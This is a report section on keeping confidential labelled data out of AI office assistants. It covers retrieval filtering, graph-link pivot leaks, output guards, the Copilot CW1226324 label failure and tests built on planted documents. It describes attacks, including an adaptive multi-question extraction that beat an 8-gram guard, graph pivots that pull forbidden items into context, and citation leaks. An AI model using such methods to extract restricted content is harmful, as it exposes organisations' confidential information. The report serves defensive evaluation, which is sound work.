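**Isolated contexts** keep restricted text out of a conversation that doesn't need it. The variables in FIDES do this. In LLMbda, a program can make a temporary copy of a conversation, clear it, use it to process a sensitive document and then discard it. The result keeps its strict label, but the main conversation stays as it was, so the note to the caterers can still go out. This works as long as the planner can pass the result along without reading it. It doesn't help a director who wants to discuss the margins with the assistant and then use the same conversation to write to the whole staff.

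**Declassification** means that someone with the authority to lower a confidentiality label does so. A director might read the parking newsletter, see that it contains nothing from the board and mark it Internal. The matching step for integrity is endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement, so an auditor can find every place where a program uses it. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data this way can't open a leak of secrets. When they removed the command, the number of banking tasks completed without attacks fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another.

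Lowering confidentiality is harder to delegate. Kolluri and colleagues let Prudentia prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, so that one approval of an emailed to-do list can replace ten approvals of the tasks on it. They left out the equivalent for confidential data because whether private information may be released usually depends on the situation. The director may be happy to let the auditors have the margins today but nobody else until Friday. A lower label on the text can't encode that rule, so Prudentia prompts the user about each message. The company gets better decisions but more interruptions.

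Automatic exceptions for short answers avoid the interruptions, but an answer's size is a poor guide to its confidentiality. A choice among *n* possible answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three. Limiting the number of bits is a sensible way to stop an attacker from slipping instructions through, because a command can't fit into a yes or no. But "Did the company make a loss last quarter?" also has a one-bit answer, and a week before publication that answer may be the most valuable information in the board paper.

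**Finer tracking** is meant to make the label fit what the model used. Software can label each field of a record separately, so that an office address doesn't take on the label of the performance review stored beside it. Costa and colleagues also describe a method from other researchers that estimates which passages influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer with only those passages in its context. The new answer can have a lower label because the model wrote it without the restricted text, and its quality was comparable. The choice of passages may still leak information, since the software processed all of them to make it. For a newsletter about parking, the method would leave out the board paper, and the risk of a leak is negligible.

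None of these answers deals with a label that is too low. *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a newsletter article about Copilot's inheritance rule, doubts that the highest label among several sources always fits the document made from them. An office lease, a hiring plan and a travel schedule might each be Internal, while a summary of all three reveals that the company is about to open a branch in a rival's home city. Combining three Internal labels still gives Internal, so only inspecting the summary would show that it needs a higher label.

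## Does it matter whether the check comes before or after the model reads?

An assistant that carries labels along with the data can read a board paper first and face a check only when it tries to send something out. Supporters of exclusion think that is too late. Restricted text that never enters the model's context can't appear in an answer, but once it enters, the company depends on every later safeguard. The experiments largely support checking before the model reads, but give much weaker support to the stricter claim that the check must also come before the ranking.

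### What each check comes too late to protect

Suppose the company has a rule that keeps Highly Confidential items out of the analyst's answers. She is still in the old project group, and she asks about last quarter. The software could apply the rule at any of four points, and at each one the text of the board papers has already travelled a little further:

| Where the check happens | What has already processed the text | Who may already have it |
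|---|---|---|
| Before ranking (pre-filter) | The index, and the service that made its vectors | Whoever runs those services |
| After ranking (post-filter) | The ranking software as well | Whoever runs those services |
| On the finished answer | The language model as well, and any tool it has called | The model's provider, and anyone the assistant has already emailed |
| In the log | Everything, including the chat history | The analyst, anyone she has told, and staff who read the log |

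Even a pre-filter leaves the text in the index. Companies often have an outside service turn their documents into vectors, and *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) points out that sensitive information may leave their control this way before the assistant writes anything. Software trained for the purpose can turn vectors back into text. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested methods that alter the vectors of each restricted class so that a search cleared for one class doesn't return passages from another. The methods kept the classes apart, but a few hundred matching pairs of original and altered vectors were enough to recover the originals. A label rule at the search step won't reduce this risk. The analyst has no access to the stored vectors, so this is a risk for the company to weigh when it chooses suppliers.

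The biggest step in the table comes when the model receives the text. Whether that is itself a loss depends on who runs the model. If the supplier that stores the company's files also runs the model in the same cloud, no new party has the board papers. But if the company sends its prompts to a different provider, that provider has the papers even if a sentence is later deleted from the answer.

No matter who runs the model, the passage may stay in the conversation and influence the next answer. A copy may also remain in stored prompts and responses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in these systems, treats these records as another source of leaks and calls retrieval the "last line of defense" before the model writes.

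### Tests of the search step

Without a permission check, a search for relevant text returns forbidden passages as readily as permitted ones. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested this on a system shared by several tenants, which are separate customers or departments whose documents sit in the same index. With no check in place, between 98% and 100% of test queries returned another tenant's data. The debate is over when to filter, since nobody in it defends having no check.

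Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 118 defence papers, cite Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) for the finding that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. They don't say what counted as exposure. The figure probably means that the search fetched at least one forbidden passage in 86.1% of queries before the filter ran. It is unlikely to be the share of answers that leaked, because a working post-filter removes forbidden passages before the model gets them.

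That reading would fit the rule in Namboothiri's related overview that authorisation comes first and defines which passages the search may consider. Under that rule, a forbidden passage in the pool is already a failure, even if no model or person ever reads it. The figure would then measure how much the filter has to remove, and how much would get through if it broke.

Filters do break, and *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs in a simulation of such failures. In one, application code filtered the results after the search, while in the other, the database applied the conditions during the search. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked on two (0.2%) and the second on none. The simulation modelled the filter bugs and ran both designs in PostgreSQL, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of how often real systems leak.

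The argument behind the experiment is more convincing than the number. When three separate systems share the work, programmers have to write code to keep them synchronized (about 1,800 lines in the systems that Budigi and Sirigiri describe, against 120), and any of it can go wrong. But their sample query lists the permission conditions by hand, and a hurried developer could leave those out too. A row security policy avoids that risk.

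The largest experiment concerns an assistant's memory. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Sibo Liu (2026) built an assistant that joins private and group conversations on its owner's behalf and records who was present when it learned each fact. The assistant then applies the participant rule to those facts instead of to documents.

Across 10,000 invented conversation histories, a search without the rule put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts (82%). Two versions of the assistant that applied the rule before ranking put none into 200,000 contexts. They also found more of the permitted evidence, because forbidden facts no longer crowded it out. When eight facts about other people competed for places, 97% of the evidence the audience was entitled to see appeared in the top five results, compared with 67% without the rule.

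The experiment also included a post-filter, which fetched the top 20 items and then dropped the forbidden ones. Like the pre-filters, it let no forbidden items through, and its recall was identical to theirs in every history. The 82% therefore supports checking items before they enter the model's context, but it gives no reason to prefer a check before ranking over one just after it.

Another result shows why a company can't judge such a system by its answers. Without the rule, four in five contexts contained something forbidden, but the model gave one person's fact in place of another's in only 7 of 9,984 judged answers. Someone checking only for that mistake would have noticed almost nothing.

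### Why a post-filter can return too few results

A post-filter can only keep results that the ranking has already selected, so if most of them are forbidden, few remain. A pre-filter avoids this practical problem.

The usual remedy is to fetch more than the model needs. Let *k* be the number of passages the model should receive and α the over-fetch factor, so that the search fetches a pool of α*k*. If a share *h* of the pool is forbidden, the filter leaves (1 − *h*)α*k* passages. The result is too short when

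(1 − h)αk < k, which means h > 1 − 1/α.

When a filter picks five results from a pool of twenty, α is 4, and up to 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the pool can be forbidden before the results run short. With 15 forbidden passages, five remain, but a sixteenth leaves the model with four. A pool of ten lowers the limit to 50%, and with a pool of five, every forbidden passage means one fewer result. Sibo Liu's post-filter also took five results from a pool of twenty. It never ran short because the eight competing facts could fill at most 40% of the pool.

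Twenty passages can be too few even when only a small part of a company's files is restricted, because restricted files are not spread evenly. The analyst's question about last quarter is the kind that board papers answer best, so passages from them could take most of the top twenty places. Once those were removed, her answer would rest on the three or four passages that remained, even if the index held hundreds of permitted passages about the quarter ranked 21st or lower.

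Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured how much the spread matters. They were hiding newly arrived documents that had failed to clear a security check in time, not labelled ones, but the arithmetic is the same. With 30% of all items hidden:

| How the hidden items were spread | Queries with too few results, pool twice the size needed | Recall with no over-fetching | Recall, pool four times the size needed |
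|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7% | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Clustered by topic | 8% | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Chosen to match the test queries | 26% | 0.38 | 1.0 |

The last row is a deliberate worst case. A filter inside the index returned the full correct set whenever enough permitted items existed.

A short result is mostly an inconvenience, but it can also reveal information. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that when a database searches everything and then removes private data, an attacker can sometimes work out hidden values from side effects of carefully chosen queries.

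Pre-filters have drawbacks too. Fast vector search uses shortcuts to avoid comparing the query with every item. Sibo Liu cites earlier work showing that filters can violate the assumptions behind those shortcuts, so the search may miss relevant passages. A filter inside the index also depends on the index having the latest label. When Xu and colleagues revoked an item in a small test database, roughly 29% to 48% of searches made through the index filter immediately afterwards still returned it. A post-filter that looked up the current record stopped returning it at once.

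In a fuller version of the same database, the typical delay was about 0.3 seconds under the looser consistency settings. Under the two strictest settings, no completed search returned a hidden item. A 0.3-second delay hardly matters to an office, but a company that copied new labels into its index once a night would have a more serious gap.

The two filters work well together. The pre-filter ensures that permitted passages fill the available places, and a second check against the current record catches any item whose label has just changed. Sibo Liu's designs use both, restricting the candidates before ranking and checking again before each call to the model.

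### Items the search reaches through links

A check on the search results covers only what the search returned. Some assistants then go further, using a knowledge graph, which is a map that connects passages to the people, companies and systems they mention. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, examined what happens to permissions in that second stage. In the analyst's company it might go like this:

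1. The search returns a department budget, which the analyst may read. The budget names a supplier.
2. The software follows a link from the budget to the supplier's entry in the graph.
3. It then follows links to other passages that mention the supplier, among them a board paper about ending the contract.

The software checks permissions only at step 1. The supplier's entry has no label of its own, because no department owns the supplier's name, so nothing stops the software at step 2. The board paper enters the context even though a direct search would have excluded it.

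Thornton tested this on 1,000 invented documents belonging to four tenants, with four levels of sensitivity. The test user had Internal clearance in one tenant. Filtered vector search leaked nothing. When the software also followed links, 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95.4%) brought at least one forbidden item into the context. Nouyep and colleagues distinguish between the share of queries that leak and the share of passages that are forbidden. The second share was much lower here, at about 16 items out of 110.

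The leaks didn't require an attack, because the documents already mentioned the same people and suppliers. Colleagues' names were the most common kind of recognised link. But in about half of the leaking queries, the documents were linked by details such as dates and sums of money, so a company couldn't solve the problem by removing a few well-known names from the graph.

The effect varied widely with the material. Queries leaked 69.5% of the time on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with departments standing in for tenants, but 8.5% of the time on the annual reports of 20 listed companies, grouped by industry. Thornton attributes the difference to how densely shared names connect the groups. Departments of one company share staff, suppliers and projects, so most organisations are probably more like Enron in this respect than like a set of unrelated firms.

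The fix is to check every item again after the software has followed the links. The same two conditions apply as before: the item must belong to the user's tenant, and its sensitivity must be no higher than the user's clearance. This second check reduced leakage to zero on all three collections and added less than a millisecond. In Thornton's version, the software follows all the links before discarding forbidden items, so the fix is a kind of post-filter. It works because it runs after the last step that can add items and before the model reads them.

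The check also removes useful material. Entries such as the supplier's belong to no tenant, so they fail the first condition and are removed along with the forbidden passages. The average context for ordinary questions shrank from 110 items to 56. Thornton suggests recording which tenants mention each name and letting through the names that the user's own tenant mentions, but has not built or tested this.

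To see how far the fix depended on accurate labels, Thornton changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels at random, and still nothing leaked. Thornton explains that the tenant condition prevents most leaks, and the test didn't change tenant names. Liu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong, which doesn't match Thornton's reported results. But if the analyst's company's files all belong to one tenant, the check depends on the sensitivity labels alone, and a board paper mislabelled Internal would pass.

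### Checking the finished answer

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a guard on the answer can make up for letting the model read protected text. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and people wrote three questions about the facts in each one. For every query, the system gave the model the three closest passages.

The guard deleted from the model's answer any 8-gram (a run of eight consecutive words or word pieces) that also occurred in a protected document, and let the rest through. Without any control, models copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from the source in 64% to 89% of cases where the policy forbade quotation. With the guard, that rate fell to 0.0%.

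The team then simulated a persistent user with software that could ask three questions, choosing each new one based on what the guard had released, deleted or refused. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the software recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with the guard switched on and identified the exact source document 42.5% of the time. On an even smaller model, it recovered 31.7% of the facts.

A fact is usually shorter than the text around it, so the model can reveal it without copying that text. If a board paper devotes a paragraph to the fall in margins, the guard can delete any sentence the model copies from that paragraph. But if the analyst asks whether margins were above 15% and the model answers no, the guard has no copied text to match. Two more questions like that would bring her close to the figure, and she might have innocent reasons for asking.

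The share of facts the simulated user recovered depended heavily on the number of questions. After one question, it was only 3.3%. A company that tested its guard with one prompt at a time would have concluded that the guard worked.

Instructing the model to summarise in its own words didn't help much either. The share of exact answers that users could get from the protected text fell by 0.4 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and didn't change on another model. The test had only 80 items and wide margins of error, so a modest benefit is possible. A filter that removed unauthorised documents before the model read them did better, as long as no labels were missing.

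The guard did reduce disclosure by a third model, Phi-4-14B. People who judged its answers without knowing which control was in place found that the guard cut the share disclosing substantial content from 66.7% to 38.9%. An answer check can also do better than matching runs of words, as the editing model in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* showed. Liu and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence against relying on a ban on copying to protect the facts, but weaker evidence against answer checks in general.

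### How gentle the tests have been

Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 (92%) report that their defence improved protection. Liu and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the problem is nearly solved. Researchers almost always tested their own defence, using attacks they had set up themselves. In 51 of the papers the attacker could ask only one question, and in another 25 none. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them to the replies.

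The choice of opponent matters particularly for offices, where an authorised user such as the analyst can be the source of the risk. Only 16 papers considered this case. Many tests also used public collections of general-knowledge questions, where a low leak rate may only mean that there was little sensitive information to leak.

The warning also applies to the studies of the search step. Thornton, Sibo Liu, and Budigi and Sirigiri each tested their own design, largely on data they had generated or labelled themselves.

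Clever wording doesn't affect a label filter, but a check on the answer has to cope with every new phrasing. The survey's counts are consistent with this difference. An adaptive attacker recovered protected information in 4% of the studies that measured access to documents, compared with 38% of those that measured copied text and 33% of those that measured leaked personal details. The last two groups contain only 14 papers in total and use a stricter test than the first, so the gap may partly reflect how researchers measured the results.

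### What a later check can catch

The case for an early check depends on the company already knowing which items are restricted. The unlabelled planning spreadsheet passes any pre-filter or post-filter that allows unlabelled files, but software that reads the draft answer may still detect the margins in it.

Some sensitive information doesn't exist until the model combines its sources. For example, an office lease, a hiring plan and a travel schedule can together reveal a new branch. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a system sufficient for such cases would need to define which combinations of material a given user may receive, and enforce those limits before it returns the combined result.

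An early check also doesn't stop the finance director's AI assistant from putting the margins from the board papers into a newsletter, because the director is allowed to read those papers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, concludes for similar reasons that verifying a user's identity before retrieval is no longer enough. Ordinary permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has the text.

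A log can also show that the earlier checks failed. A pre-filter that wrongly lets the spreadsheet through doesn't trigger an alert, because the spreadsheet passed its rule.

By the time someone finds the spreadsheet in the log, the analyst may have put the margins in a presentation, and a colleague's assistant may have summarised the presentation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* therefore calls for records that let an organisation find every result derived from a wrongful read, at any later step.

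The more detailed those records are, the less the company has to withdraw. Xu and colleagues tested this with documents that an attacker had planted in an index. They found all of the planted material whether they withdrew everything from the same source, everything from the same batch, or only the affected items and what came from them. But collateral removal of harmless documents was about 83% by source, 43% by batch, and zero when the records identified the exact items. In the analyst's company, if the log recorded only the team site, finance might have to take down the whole site for a week while someone searched it. They could remove just one spreadsheet if the log recorded the file.

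## Do label rules hold in deployed products?

For some weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot did not run the early check on emails in two mail folders. It summarised emails there that employees had labelled Confidential, even though administrators had written DLP rules to keep those emails from Copilot.

### The Copilot failure of early 2026

Microsoft tracked the fault as advisory CW1226324. According to the wording quoted by Windows Central, Copilot's work chat was summarising emails "even though these email messages have a sensitivity label applied" and the organisation had a DLP policy. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Sent Items and Drafts. The fault did not seem to affect other folders, according to Tony Redmond's article *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) on Microsoft 365 for IT Pros.

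Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the fault began. Microsoft says customers first reported it on 21 January, but The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's log of alerts, could not establish whether that date marked the first complaint or an update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February, 13 days later. It identified the code issue and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem. The patch was still rolling out on 10 February. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout to the remaining systems, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

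Few people noticed the advisory at first. An administrator could easily mistake its opening line, that Copilot chat was "improperly summarizing email messages", for a complaint about bad summaries. The news site BleepingComputer drew attention to the advisory about two weeks later. The problem affected Redmond's own organisation, and he learned of it from a reader's comment.

Microsoft disclosed little about the scale of the incident. TechInformed found that public copies of the incident feed left out how many organisations were affected, how many emails were processed and when the defect entered the software. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, but the fault affected only companies that had both labelled emails and a rule covering them, so the seat count doesn't show how many people were affected.

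Redmond called for a post-incident report explaining, among other things, whether the fault had always existed or a later change introduced it. Microsoft does not appear to have published one. It told The Stack that the fix was a "configuration update", which explains little more than "code issue" does.

### What the failure meant

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". But it conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended, because Copilot was designed to exclude protected content.

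The location of the emails supports the claim about access. Sent Items and Drafts hold messages that the user wrote, and Copilot searches with the user's own permissions. If the finance director emailed the quarter's margins to the chair under a restricted label, the fault would not have given them to the analyst, because the analyst's Copilot can't search the director's mailbox. But Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations, so the claim is based on how the product works and on Microsoft's own statement.

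Critics replied that the rule existed to control what Copilot processes, and Microsoft's announcement of the rule supports them. Microsoft said in 2024 that the rule was meant to keep sensitive content from being readily available for users to copy elsewhere and from being processed by Copilot as grounding data. Such a rule fails when Copilot summarises the email, whoever reads the summary. The director's Copilot could have drawn on the message to the chair while drafting a note to all staff. A law firm that had promised to keep AI away from a client's correspondence would have broken that promise even if nobody new read the correspondence.

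The statement that policies remained intact is therefore true only of the settings. The administrators' rules were still in place, but ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot did not apply them in the two folders.

Commentators drew different lessons from this. Harry Mylonas, a specialist in cloud governance, told The Stack that many executives think applying a label satisfies their duty of care, but that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Redmond called the incident an embarrassing glitch and wondered how Microsoft had tested the software, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential messages. But in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026), he also dismissed much of the public reaction as overblown, because all software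 has bugs and Microsoft fixed this one promptly after acknowledging it.

A single fault affecting two folders is poor evidence that Copilot routinely leaks confidential material, but it is good evidence for Mylonas's narrower claim. The affected customers had labelled their emails and written the rule correctly, and neither step helped them.

A second control, such as encryption without the EXTRACT right, would not necessarily have helped either. This encryption doesn't restrict the person who applied it, so Copilot would have passed that check too for messages in the sender's own folders. A company that wants two independent barriers has to make sure they don't share the same exception.

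There seems to be no public report of a label rule failing to block Google's Gemini or another maker's office assistant from using labeled content. This is only weak evidence that those products are more reliable. News of CW1226324 took two weeks to spread even though Microsoft had told its customers about it. A smaller maker with fewer customers using label rules could have a similar fault that nobody writes about.

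### What the rule does not cover

CW1226324 was a fault in something the rule was supposed to do. Microsoft also documents cases in which a labelled item escapes the rule although the software is working as designed:

| Situation | What happens | Date of the source |
|---|---|---|
| A user uploads a file with a prompt | DLP checks only the typed text | Microsoft, April 2026 |
| The item is a calendar invitation | The rule does not apply | Microsoft, April 2026 |
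| The sender sent the email before 1 January 2025 | The rule does not apply | Microsoft, April 2026 |
| The file is on a laptop or in another company's cloud | The rule did not apply until Microsoft extended it, in a rollout due to finish by the end of June 2026 | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| An administrator has just changed the policy | The change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot | Microsoft, April 2026 |
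| Someone labels a file while it is open | The rule applies from the next time the file is opened | Microsoft, unofficial copy of June 2026 |
| Copilot finds a blocked item in a search | The item can still appear in the citations | Microsoft, April 2026 |

Staff will probably find the gap in uploads first. When a user refers to a stored file from within an Office program, Copilot checks the DLP policy before it retrieves the content, according to Microsoft, and shows an apology if the policy forbids it. Copilot does not check uploaded files this way. If the director asks about a board paper stored in SharePoint and gets a refusal, the obvious next step is to download the paper and drag it into the prompt, which will seem much the same to the director.

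Encryption may close that gap, though the evidence is a single case. In *Copilot Cannot Open a File Protected with a Sensitivity Label and Encryption*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Mountain Pond (2026) describes uploading an encrypted spreadsheet through the browser. The label gave the user both VIEW and EXTRACT rights, so Copilot should have been able to use the text, but it accepted the file and could not read it. The only reply was AI-generated and suggested that Copilot can decrypt files in SharePoint or open in Office, but not necessarily uploads. The failure kept the text from Copilot, but it also blocked a user whom the company wanted to allow.

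Microsoft's April 2026 list of where the rule works does not mention text in an open browser tab. The rule may not apply when a director reads board papers in a browser with an assistant in the side panel, so the company should test that case before relying on the rule.

Documentation can also lag behind the product. The unofficial June copy still listed only files in SharePoint and OneDrive as supported while Microsoft was extending the rule to local files. During the preview, the product lagged instead. An older version of Microsoft's page warned that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in chat but would summarise it if the user asked from inside the document.

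Some companies can't use the rule because it requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences or an add-on, according to *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, a tutorial from October (Bertram, 2026). A company with Copilot and the cheaper E3 licence can publish a Highly Confidential label but can't apply the rule to files with that label.

### What a citation gives away

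Accounts differ on how much a blocked item reveals. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes the March 2025 experiment with invented Icelandic regulations, in which the blocked files disappeared from the answer altogether. In Redmond's February 2026 test, the assistant acknowledged that a relevant email existed. Bertram's tutorial lists citations and titles among the details that still leak in October 2026.

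Microsoft's page for April 2026 is the best guide, and its wording explains the differences. According to one passage, blocked items "still appear in the citations", but according to a table lower down, an item only "could be" available there. A blocked item may therefore appear for some requests and not others, so a company should assume that users can see the item's title.

That matters most for files with informative names. If the rule blocks a document called "Proposal to close the Leeds factory", the analyst can learn the board's main secret from the citation alone. Neutral file names reduce the risk. Hiding the site from Copilot's search, or removing her access to it, protects the title as well as the text.

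Microsoft could choose to drop these citations. The June copy of its page describes another rule, then in preview, that keeps Copilot from using emails sent by outsiders because they might contain hidden instructions. Under that rule, Copilot leaves the email out of both the answer and the citations. For labelled items, the link is useful to the director but risky for the analyst to have, and the administrator has no documented setting to control who gets it.

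### Tests by practitioners

Redmond's test in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros used one email. He wrote a message about an invented "Project Bunny", gave it the Confidential label and sent it, which put a copy in Sent Items. He then asked Copilot Chat for information about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because the message was marked as sensitive.

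By then Microsoft's fix had reached his organisation. The test shows that the repaired rule worked on one message in a folder where it had recently failed. There is no matching result from before the repair, so the test doesn't show what the fault looked like. Copilot's remark about why it withheld the content is only model-generated text.

Bertram uses a stronger design, which compares Copilot's answers with and without the rule. The administrator puts two files on a SharePoint site that nobody uses for real work, one with the restricted label and one without, and picks a test user who can open both. Before the rule exists, that user asks Copilot a question and saves the answer, then asks the same question again after the administrator turns the rule on. Any difference is much easier to attribute to the rule than in a test that starts with the rule already on. Bertram next tries citations,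 uploaded files and programs where enforcement may differ.

The tutorial also shows why a test should cover more than one control. It quotes Microsoft's warning that the BlockContentAnalysisServices setting leaves labelled content available in Teams and Copilot Chat. Yet when Practical 365 tried the setting, Copilot Chat could cite a labelled document but not summarise it. On that evidence, the setting protected more than Microsoft promised, but Microsoft has not committed to keeping the extra protection.

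Each of these tests covers a single organisation's copy of the service, known as a tenant. One leak proves that a rule can fail, but a test that finds no leak proves much less, partly because Microsoft releases changes gradually, so two companies may be running different versions on the same day.

Repeating the test helps detect faults that occur at random, but not faults that depend on where an item is stored. If a fault lets restricted text through at random in 14% of requests, 20 requests will all come back clean about one time in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 20 clean answers rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence, while 300 rule out rates above about 1%. CW1226324 depended on the folder, so a thousand requests about files in SharePoint would have missed it. Testing ten planted items in ten different places is therefore more useful than making a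 thousand requests about one of them.

### Testing a rule with planted documents

A company can combine the best parts of these tests. The method is to plant documents containing invented facts and check which of those facts come back in Copilot's answers:

1. **Write the documents in pairs.** Each one contains a fact that exists nowhere else, such as the budget of a made-up project. One of the pair gets the restricted label, and the other, the control, gets a label that the rule allows. Put a second invented word in the title of the labelled file, to distinguish a leaked title from leaked content.
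2. **Spread the pairs around.** Useful places include SharePoint, OneDrive, a laptop, Sent Items, Drafts and the inbox. Emails from before 2025 are hard to fake, so for those the tester needs a harmless old message with a suitable label.
3. **Ask before the rule is on.** The test user must be able to open every item. Allow at least a day for new files to enter the search index, then ask about each project and save the answers. If Copilot can't find a labelled fact at this stage, its absence later proves nothing.
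4. **Run the rule in simulation mode.** This shows which items the rule would match before it starts to block anyone's work.
5. **Turn the rule on and wait.** Four hours is the documented maximum delay, and any open file has to be closed and reopened.
6. **Ask the same questions in a new conversation.** The old one already contains the facts from the earlier answers, and Copilot could repeat them without touching the files.

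The control document is what makes the second round of answers interpretable:

| Labelled fact in the answer? | Control fact in the answer? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The rule worked for this item and this question |
| Yes | Yes | The rule did not apply here |
| No | No | The search failed, so the test is inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Someone may have swapped the labels, or the rule lists the wrong one |

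*Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) recommends the same pair of tests for a different control. The administrator runs one prompt that should trigger the rule and one that should not, then checks the audit log for the block, because a rule can look fine in the policy list and never fire. *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) describes a rule meant to stop staff from pasting personal data into public AI sites. The policy existed and the test data were valid, but the paste went through, and the log attributed the result to a rule the administrator had never written.

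The questions should include some that Copilot can answer without quoting anything. A tester could write ten labelled documents, toss a coin for each to decide whether its project was approved or rejected, and ask Copilot for the ten outcomes. A model with no access to the text would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly. If Copilot gets them all right, the documents' content is reaching its answers, even if it never quotes them.

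When an assistant refuses, a tester can't tell from outside whether the software kept the text from the model or the model received it and declined to repeat it. Microsoft states that Copilot doesn't access the content of blocked items. A tester can catch a leak by planting a document, but can't confirm Microsoft's statement that way.

The company should also repeat the test after the rollout, perhaps weekly with a script and a few planted items, because CW1226324 could affect customers who had changed nothing. A company could have found that fault without waiting for Microsoft's advisory or a press report if it had kept a labelled email about an invented project in a test user's Sent Items and asked Copilot about it every Monday.

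## How complete and accurate are labels in practice?

Testers can plant documents to check whether a rule blocks files with the restricted label, but because they choose those labels themselves, the test doesn't measure how many of the company's real board papers are labeled correctly. If a rule blocks only Highly Confidential items, the assistant can read a board paper whose label is too low or missing. A label that is too high keeps the assistant away from material that anyone in the company could use.

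Three measures help to tell these failures apart. *Coverage* is the share of all files that have any label. *Recall* is the share of restricted files that have the restricted label. *Precision* is the share of files with the restricted label that belong in that class. Suppose the analyst's company has 1,000 files, of which 100 should be Highly Confidential:

| Label on the file | Files that should be Highly Confidential | Other files |
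|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | 60 | 20 |
| A lower label | 15 | 605 |
| No label | 25 | 275 |

Coverage is 70%, because 700 of the 1,000 files have a label. Recall is 60%, because the rule withholds 60 of the 100 restricted files and misses the other 40. Precision is 75%, because 60 of the 80 files it withholds are restricted and the other 20 are not.

Software can measure coverage quickly because it only has to check whether each file has a label. To measure recall or precision, someone has to read files and decide which label each one should have. Coverage is therefore the easiest of the three figures to publish, but it is the least useful for judging whether a company's board papers are labeled correctly.

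### How much organisations label

Sound figures are hard to find even for coverage. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) examined 1,000 organisations and states that only one in ten "had labeled files". Varonis sells data security software, and its report doesn't explain how it chose the organisations or what counted as having labelled files. Taken literally, the phrase means nine in ten organisations had no labelled files. It may instead refer to some minimum share of files, in which case the figure can't be compared with those from other sources.

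EPC Group (2026), a consultancy, reports that most of the more than 700 Microsoft 365 customers it audited had set up labels but did little to enforce them. Its guide also describes what would follow if 85% of a company's content had no label, but that figure is hypothetical. Independent surveys of label coverage in ordinary companies are hard to find, and neither the audit result nor the hypothetical can substitute for one.

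Better evidence comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD), whose auditors looked at documents already known to be sensitive. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers CUI, material that is sensitive but not secret, such as personnel and contract records. Staff must put "CUI" at the top and bottom of each document and add a block on the first page that names the responsible office and any limits on who may receive the document.

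The auditors checked 300 documents that nine parts of the department had identified as CUI. Of these, 139 (46%) had no CUI header and footer, and 145 (48%) had no first-page block. Every document in the sample should have had these markings, so the share that did is a form of recall, about 54% for headers and footers. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, so these results can't be generalized to the whole department.

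Results also varied widely around the average. All 44 documents from an Army support command lacked the header and footer, but only one of 43 from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency did. Some staff had forgotten the marking or didn't know that drafts needed it. Others were limited by their software. The Army command stored documents in a registry whose drop-down menu offered an older marking, "For Official Use Only", but not CUI. An Air Force unit had relied on a marking tool in its email program and lost it when the department moved to Office 365.

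Marking was worse in emails. The auditors picked 370 people and had administrators search the emails each person had sent on one random date for terms such as "CUI". The search found 31 sensitive emails, of which 27 lacked the header and footer. It would have missed any sensitive email that mentioned neither a marking nor a known programme.

The department's own figures look much better. In the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), units reported that the first-page block was missing from 9% of over 48,000 documents from 2023 and 11% of 26,000 from 2024. The inspectors contrasted this with the 48% in the earlier audit and concluded that the problem was more widespread than the units reported. The samples differ, so the gap doesn't prove misreporting, but a company that asks each department to report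 on its own labelling should have someone else check a sample.

Choosing an Office label from a menu takes less work than filling in a block by hand, so office staff may do better than these units. Still, the audits are a reason not to assume that people mark documents just because a policy tells them to.

### How well people choose the level

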